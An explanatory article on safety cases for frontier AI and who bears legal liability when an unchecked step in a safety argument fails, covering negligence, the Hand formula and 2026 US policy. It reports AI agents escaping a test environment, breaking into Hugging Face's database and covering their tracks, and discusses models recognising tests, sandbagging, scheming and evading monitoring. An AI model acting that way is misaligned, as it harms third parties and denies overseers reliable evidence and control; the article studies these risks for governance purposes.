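# Who pays when a frontier AI developer's safety argument rests on steps nobody could check?

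## What is a safety case, and what is liability?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began adopting the practice around 2024. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means a duty to pay the person harmed. The question of who pays arises when a developer releases a model because its safety case looked sound, one step in the argument turns out to be wrong, and somebody gets hurt.

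### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system the argument covers, who can use it and which safeguards are in place. The objectives define how safe the system must be. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if they are all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results and expert reports, supports those claims. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. A list of precautions is not enough, because the developer must also explain why they make the risk acceptable. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision.

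Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a language model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer makes an "inability argument", which is that the model lacks the skills to cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into red lines, which are dangerous capabilities the model must not have, and tests the model for each. People tend to get more out of a model after its release, by prompting it better or building software around it, so the developer also leaves a margin for a year of such gains. Once the gains exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

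A premise is a statement that the safety case relies on to reach its conclusion, such as that the model failed every test of its skill at cyberattacks. An inference is a step from evidence to conclusion, such as concluding from those failures that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Either can be wrong without the other. For example, the test record may be accurate but the inference bad, because the testers prompted the model clumsily or tested the wrong skills.

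Steps also differ in how much support they have. Some have been tested. The developer ran the evaluation, the model scored below the line, and another team with the same model and script could run it again. Others rest on expert judgement. In the sketch, a panel of named experts sets the red lines, and no experiment shows that a model just below a line is harmless. In other steps, the developer simply assumes that people will use the system roughly as expected, or that the safeguards will work about as well as hoped. Real steps are often a mix of these. For example, the margin for a year of gains is an assumption supported by a forecast from past trends.

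An unverified inference is a step that nobody has tested directly or that nobody can yet test. The sketch almost has to include one, because a few weeks of testing cannot measure a yearly rate of one in ten million. A judgement or an assumption has to link the test scores to that number.

This defect also occurs outside AI. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, looked for simplifications of this sort in two very different arguments. One concerned a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products, and the other was the book-length argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found simplifications at every level of uncertainty. They advise listing each one and defending it as "true enough" for the decision at hand, alongside existing methods for stating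 confidence in a safety case. That seems right, because a reviewer can challenge an assumption that is written down. But writing it down does not make it any truer, and somebody still has to decide whether to proceed on it.

### From reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without thinking comprehensively about how its own system might fail. British regulations of 1992 made the safety case a legal requirement in offshore oil and gas. Aviation adopted it too, and by 2014 about three quarters of British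 military aircraft had a safety case in one standard graphical notation.

There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and it is hard to produce for rare accidents. Most practitioners consider them effective. Critics argue that an adequate case is very difficult to write or review, so a bad one gives false comfort. Safety engineers call bad cases "paper safety", meaning documents that rubber-stamp a decision somebody has already made.

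Some danger remains even with a good safety case. Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it, and then record what is left as residual risk. A designated risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop once further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Accepting the risk is an engineering and management decision, while liability law determines whether the risk owner must pay if the accident happens.

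Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to the period before release. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under its guidelines, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI still calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that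 matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

Feakins and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than a lack of rigour. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which engineers consider safe because of decisions made throughout design and construction, with tests such as firing birds at the engines forming one part of the argument. AI developers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. This argument depends heavily on the step from "we found nothing" to "there is nothing to find". OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, partly address the criticism by covering training itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as open the more basic question of whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

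### How liability works

In the United States, most claims for accidental injury fall under tort law, which judges in each state have built up case by case. The usual claim is for negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant (the person who sues) has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist. The driver owed other road users reasonable care (duty) and failed to take it by looking at the phone (breach). That failure led to the collision (causation), which broke the cyclist's leg (damage). If the driver had been watching the road and the cyclist had swerved out without warning, the claim would fail for lack of a breach, even though the cyclist was injured.

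Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. Suppose a manufacturing flaw makes the handle of a new kettle snap off, and the boiling water scalds the owner. The owner generally has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. Claims about a poor design often come closer to negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes product liability as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. It also describes a threshold problem for AI, which is whether software is a "product" at all. In May 2024, there was little case law on this question, and the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object.

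Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Someone who keeps a tiger behind an excellent fence must still pay if the tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour. American courts apply this rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, including storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity belongs on the list, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

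A claimant who wins normally receives compensation, which is money meant to cover losses such as medical bills, missed wages and pain. Sometimes a court also awards punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish the defendant or deter others. American courts generally reserve these for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. The driver who glanced at a phone would probably pay only compensation, but one who raced drunk past a school might have to pay punitive damages too.

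All of this already applies to AI developers in principle, but van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical case where it becomes difficult. A user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The developer may be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against such behaviour. But a court may find that the harm was unforeseeable, which usually defeats the claim. There may also be several companies between the developer and the victim that each adapted the model or built on it. And some victims of such thefts might never learn that an AI system was involved.

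Another difficulty is who bears the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court on a disputed point or lose it. In a safety case review, the developer has to show that the system is safe, but an injured person who sues for negligence has to show that the developer was careless. A step that nobody could check therefore tends to count against the developer before release and against the injured person after an accident.

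### Paying afterwards or obeying rules beforehand

Liability applies after harm occurs, while regulation sets rules that a company must follow beforehand. A regulator can penalise a breach even if nobody was injured. Frontier developers already face some rules of this kind. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act.

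Regulation and liability overlap. American courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but following every rule does not by itself protect a company from a claim unless a legislature has decided that it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each accident on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. But if they had to choose, they would choose regulation, because lawsuits deal badly with harms that nobody can trace to one developer. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages does less to deter the largest disasters.

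### The American position in late 2026

The Trump administration has leaned the other way. To pass a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the test environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. On September 15, Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", and urged Congress to refuse the labs a liability exemption.

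Whether the labs had asked for a liability exemption is less clear than Bessent suggested. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" in his slowdown plan. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

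By October this had become a policy. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump, who had rejected new safeguards, said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On October 9 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

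The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29, the same month that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework for AI models as effectively a licensing system. The tone towards companies may have softened since October. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the site of the software vendor Emergent and so a weak source, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. On its face, this would limit penalties from government agencies but not private lawsuits.

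Lawyers doubt that existing law is adequate to settle who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or on how careful a developer has to be, and a model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the business that deploys it. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software acting on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as cautioning that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Members of Congress have drafted bills to close this gap. Courts may be slow to close it, since a tort case can take years and the vast majority of viable claims settle before any judgment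 that could guide later courts.

There are three broad ways to deal with a step in a safety case that nobody could check. In a premise challenge, someone disputes that step, either before release or in court. A conditional licence permits use of the model only with named safety measures and only while stated conditions hold. Liability for unmeasured risk makes the developer bear the cost of risk that nobody could quantify.

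## Which steps in a safety argument cannot be checked?

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that looks after software and office systems for businesses. The agent reads files, runs code and logs in to its customers' accounts, often for hours without a person approving each action. The developer's target is that the chance of the agent causing a severe accident in its first year must stay below 1 in 10,000. In the safety case, the developer puts the actual chance at one in a million. The argument for that figure has five steps:

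1. The tests drew out the model's full abilities.
2. The model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.
3. Monitoring catches harmful acts in time to stop them.
4. Security holds, so the agent stays inside the systems its customers have opened to it.
5. The developer's estimate of the remaining harm is right.

The agent is fictional, but real developers relied on steps like these in 2025 and 2026, and some evidence exists for each.

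### Finding everything the model can do

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, because a model can also fail when the testers prompt it badly or stop too soon. In 2026 OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. After more evidence and evaluations, it concluded that Astra did (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer that stopped after the first round of tests would have been left with a lower estimate of its model's ability.

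Testing is sometimes inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. That was sensible, but it made the safety argument depend more on whether the safeguards work than on what the model can do.

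A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One of the most detailed safety cases any developer has published is Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that DeepMind offered no proof that the model had not sandbagged. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the tools, memory and other software that would surround it in use. Such additions can give a model abilities it did not have in the test.

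The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its weak points. They could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or it was only research, and they judged it by the stricter standard a release decision would require.

### From the test to the real world

Even a complete list of a model's abilities would not show how the model uses them. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

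Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a model is harmless, and a harmless model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to almost 99%. If a dangerous model would recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 81%. The test's value therefore depends on how often dangerous models pass it, and developers have few dangerous models on which to measure that rate.

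In the DeepMind review, the reviewers judged each result by whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. DeepMind's case depended on the model lacking stealth (the ability to act without being noticed) and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances and who is watching). For stealth, the reviewers found "moderate confirmation" that the model did not reliably match the most skilled humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked that level of stealth in actual use. For both abilities, the tests gave much less support to the claim about actual use, which was the one that mattered for release, than to the claim about test performance.

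Results like these also go out of date. Situational awareness makes a product more useful, so a developer has commercial reasons to train more of it into the next version. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Timing is also a problem. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and has a commercial interest in deeper access for evaluators, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

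### Catching harmful acts

Developers have some direct evidence that monitoring works. In July 2026 OpenAI took a small set of internal situations in which a model had misbehaved and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

Replaying old cases is a good test of whether the company had learned from its known incidents. It provides weaker evidence about new ones, because every case was included because somebody had already noticed a problem. A reviewer would want to know how the monitoring performs on behaviour nobody has seen yet, which the replay cannot show. The developer also graded its own misses.

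Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make before it safely continues frontier development: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong evaluations suggest that the model has no inclination to do so, the model never attempted subversion while staff were using it, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitoring is weak, the record of internal use will look clean whether or not the model attempted subversion.

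Many safety cases also rely on people to read what the monitors flag. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that similar oversight would restrain an AI of similar skill. The reviewers thought this comparison was weak. AI systems work faster and at greater scale, and may produce more than people can read, while human overseers get tired of alerts and tend to trust automated output. Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp. One of the doubts they rated high and left unresolved was that an agent could act faster than its overseers could respond.

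### Keeping the agent inside

Of these steps, security has the plainest recent counterexample, the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test, and the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

By August OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

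Repeated attack by a capable model is probably the best evidence available for the security step, but it covers only the weaknesses that today's models can find. It also concerns the developer's own network, whereas the agent in the example will work on customers' networks, which the developer neither built nor controls. DeepMind's case is limited in the same way because it covers use inside Google, under Google's oversight. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They recommend that developers ship models with written conditions of safe use, as makers of railway and automotive components do.

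Security failures can also damage the evidence for other steps. In the RobotCorp exercise, the coding agent wrote some of the tests that people would later use to judge its code. Company policy barred the agent from the safety case and the review process, but no mechanism enforced the policy, so a breach might go unseen.

### Estimating the harm that remains

A developer can support its estimate of the remaining harm only if it has said what counts as harm. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. They took it to mean losses above $1 billion, between 100 and 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument but still concluded that the case would hold in the near future. It did not quantify the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

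The RobotCorp team required the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. It defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team split the allowed risk equally between harm involving human malice and harm without it, at 1 in 20,000 each. It then split the allowance for harm without malice equally between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each.

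The team did not derive the 1 in 10,000 at the top. It acknowledged this, along with not having assessed confidence, and rated the problem "moderate". That seems lenient, because every smaller figure depends on the top one. The RobotCorp case was an unfinished exercise, though, and the team concluded that it could justify spending money on more controls and evidence but not yet releasing the agent. A real developer could use equally precise fractions to hide the same gap.

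### What five small doubts add up to

Suppose the developer in the example is 95% sure of each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The developer should therefore expect the argument to fail nearly a quarter of the time, even with little doubt about any single step.

The steps may not be independent. If all five only ever fail together, because of a single hidden problem, the chain holds with probability 0.95. If no two steps ever fail together, their 0.05 chances of failure add up to 0.25, and the chain holds with probability 0.75. Any other pattern of failure gives a probability between these two. The real figure may well be higher than the 0.77 for independent steps, since a model that recognises tests would undermine both the inventory of its abilities and the prediction of its behaviour.

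*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does a similar calculation for part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which has seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. Multiplying the confidences gives this figure, and so does adding up the doubts, which is the more pessimistic method. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach for steps that involve judging uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. For the five-step argument, the developer would need to be about 99% confident in each step.

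Two separate arguments can support a claim more reliably than one. If each is 95% reliable and they fail independently, both fail only once in 400 times. But the second argument adds nothing if the same flaw defeats both. The RobotCorp team relied on the assumption that its checks of the agent's code did not share a way to fail, and recorded this assumption as open and of high severity.

The 95% figure is only an illustration. Barrett and Fox's team found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence. They tried using language models as a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible, though a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. The team tried to quantify confidence mainly because doing so exposes weak steps and leads to a better safety case.

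### When a flawed argument is most of the risk

Even if a step in the safety argument fails, the agent may be harmless for reasons the developer never considered. Estimating the total risk therefore requires estimating how likely harm is both if the argument is sound and if it is flawed.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main case. When experts calculate that a disaster has a tiny probability, that number applies only if their reasoning is correct. The total is:

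chance of harm = (chance of harm if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance of harm if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In the example, the developer estimates the chance of a severe accident at one in a million if its argument is sound. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. With a 0.77 chance that the argument is sound, the overall chance of a severe accident is 0.000001 × 0.77 + 0.001 × 0.23, or about 2.3 in 10,000. That is more than 200 times the developer's estimate and more than twice its target.

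Over 99% of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the developer improved its safeguards enough to cut the first figure to one in a billion, the total would barely change, whereas finding and fixing doubtful steps would reduce it far more. To get the total under 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to be about 90% sure of the whole chain, which means about 98% sure of each step if the steps are independent.

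No argument supports the one-in-a-thousand figure. If it were one in a hundred thousand, the total would be about 3 in a million, well inside the target. The total also depends on whether the steps fail independently. If all five would fail together, the chain holds with probability 0.95 and the total falls to about 0.5 in 10,000, which meets the target. So whether the release is acceptable depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. The method of Ord and his co-authors cannot supply them, but it does stop the developer from ignoring them and reporting one in a million.

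### Why more testing may not settle it

A developer might hope to show instead that the risk is small by running the agent for a long time without an accident. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. When p is small, that value is about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials in total if one fails.

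The trials also have to be representative, and what counts as a trial depends on the claim. RobotCorp's target covers three months, so 30,000 trials would take 7,500 years of operation. The target in the example covers a year, so the same number of trials would take 30,000 years. Counting tasks instead of years does not help, because the acceptable risk per task shrinks in proportion. Running thousands of copies in simulation would save time, but the developer would again have to show that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Thirty thousand repetitions of nearly the same task would also be much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent trials.

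The same arithmetic applies to other industries but, as with aircraft, tests are only one part of their safety arguments. Their engineers also know how the parts work and fail, whereas AI developers know much less about why a model behaves as it does. The DeepMind reviewers concluded that, for decisions where severe harm is possible, testing the behaviour of an opaque model cannot give enough assurance by itself.

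### Keeping a record of doubt

If some steps in a safety argument will stay uncertain, the developer can at least record which ones. Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems, provides a structured way to do this, in which the developer examines its safety case from three directions.

The developer first takes the positive view, checking that each claim follows from the claims and evidence beneath it and that every step has a stated justification. For the negative view, people then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a premise or an inference. "The model may have recognised this test and adjusted its behaviour" is specific enough because it identifies a particular step and suggests what evidence would answer it, while "Testing is imperfect" is too vague. The developer can answer a defeater with evidence, remove it by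 changing the system or narrowing the claim, or leave it open.

The developer has to assess the risk from each residual doubt, communicate it, and have someone accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A developer cannot meet this standard by just listing its defeaters and proceeding, which is broadly what the reviewers thought DeepMind had done.

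The RobotCorp team's register of doubts has 18 entries, each with the claim in question, the reason for doubt, its status and its severity. Some of the doubts could be settled with better definitions, but others have no available test. One is that employees may change how they work after months alongside the agent, in ways that nobody can foresee. The team rated this doubt high in severity and wrote that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it.

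A developer with a long register has to choose which defeaters to address first. Barrett and Fox's team suggest ranking them by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend explicitly tasking outsiders with finding flaws. An honest register also matters legally because it records what the developer knew before anything went wrong.

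Much of the detailed published criticism comes from a small group. Stephen Barrett led the DeepMind review, the RobotCorp study and the 2025 paper on confidence. Bloomfield took part in the review and the study, applying a method he had helped to invent. Developers may reasonably object to some of the group's standards. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, reached a similar view from their own reading of the literature. They also criticise the underlying research. In one published template, for example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

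### Assumptions that nobody tested

Some steps go unchecked only because nobody examined them. DeepMind's argument that scheming would require great stealth relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind said it supported this premise with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph of analogy and no worked examples.

The reviewers then found counterexamples in the public record. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases nobody was hiding anything, but a single change went through a privileged route and the ordinary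 controls failed to stop it. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The reviewers could check this premise by searching for past accidents, without any new science.

The same kind of failure had fatal results in British military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

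The Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ still gave its approval. By the rule of three, 30 years without a particular kind of accident shows only that its yearly rate across the fleet is probably below one in ten. The assumption survived because each organisation treated it as settled, although engineers could have examined the duct and the fuel pipes at any time.

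OpenAI now requires reviews that might catch such assumptions. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, its staff must prepare safety cases, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. The requirements emphasize containing the model during research, testing its alignment and closely monitoring it during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale at release. They largely overlap with the prediction, monitoring and security steps in the example.

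OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Assessors with an employee's level of access can check whether the monitoring covers every use of a model and whether a mechanism enforces a ban on some action. But they could not observe an accident rate of one in a million, so the developer's estimate of the remaining harm would still rest on judgement.

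## When is it negligent to rely on an unchecked step?

Relying on an untested assumption is not careless in itself. Drivers assume that other cars will stop at red lights, and courts do not blame them for it. In a negligence claim, the court judges a developer's decision by what a reasonable developer would have known and done at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove carelessness. The claimant has to show that the developer should have done more to guard against the doubtful step being wrong, such as running another test, adding a safeguard, or delaying or cancelling the release.

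### The Hand formula

The best-known test for how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for leaving nobody on board. Hand wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P × L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

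Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so lawyers and economists usually apply the formula to the reduction. Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < size of the loss × reduction in its probability

Suppose a $20 million test programme might prevent a $10 billion loss. The cost is 0.2% of the loss, so the developer is careless to skip the programme if it would cut the probability of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. A cut from 0.5% to 0.2% is worth $30 million, so the developer should pay for the programme. If the programme would only cut the probability from 0.5% to 0.4%, the benefit is $10 million and the developer can reasonably decline.

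The same test applies to each further increase in caution. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from basic to advanced costs an extra $40 million and reduces expected harm by $1 billion. Moving from advanced to comprehensive costs another $150 million and reduces it by a further $800 million. By Hand's formula, a developer that stopped at the advanced programme would be careless, even though it had spent five times what the basic one costs.

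### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations rely on probabilities that somebody has supplied. For an unverified inference, credible estimates of those probabilities can differ by a factor of thousands. The table shows what a $20 million programme would be worth if it halved the chance of a $10 billion loss.

| Chance of the loss without the programme | Value of halving it | Careless to skip the programme? |
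|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Yes |

For the office agent, the chance of a severe accident was about 2.3 in 10,000, assuming that a flawed safety argument would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident. If the accident would cost $10 billion, a programme that eliminated the whole risk would be worth $2.3 million, and the developer could skip it without being careless if it cost more than that. If a flawed argument instead carried a one-in-a-hundred chance, the same programme would be worth $23 million, and skipping it would be careless if it cost less than that.

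If a juror averages the experts' estimates, the verdict can depend on how much weight each expert gets. Suppose five experts put the chance at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. If the juror weights them equally, halving the risk is worth about $11 million, and the developer could reasonably skip the programme. If the juror gives the most worried expert 40% of the weight and divides the rest equally, halving the risk is worth about $21 million, and the developer was careless to skip it. In both cases, at least 90% of the value comes from the most worried expert's estimate.

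In practice, jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan notes that in car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its conscious decisions about release and the overall fatality rate. Jurors in an AI case would probably look at how the developer handled its doubts, since nobody could give them a reliable number. Two juries could easily reach different verdicts on the same facts. A jury that cannot decide should find for the developer, because the claimant has the burden of proof.

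English judges have sometimes put less weight on cost. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground injured a woman on the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords decided for the club because the risk was so small. Lord Reid added that if a club could not play without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all, however difficult the precautions were. Hand's formula, by contrast, lets a high enough cost excuse a large risk. English courts do weigh cost when the risk is smaller.

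### What the developer should have known

Courts usually require that the developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but not necessarily the exact way it happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that warnings from AI experts, and developers' own acknowledgement of a danger, make it easier to show that misuse was foreseeable. They also say foreseeability is pliable. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. States could disagree about AI misuse, as they have about gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

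A developer would now struggle to claim it was surprised if its AI agents hacked into another company's systems. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) mentions several more disclosures by AI companies, some involving government websites.

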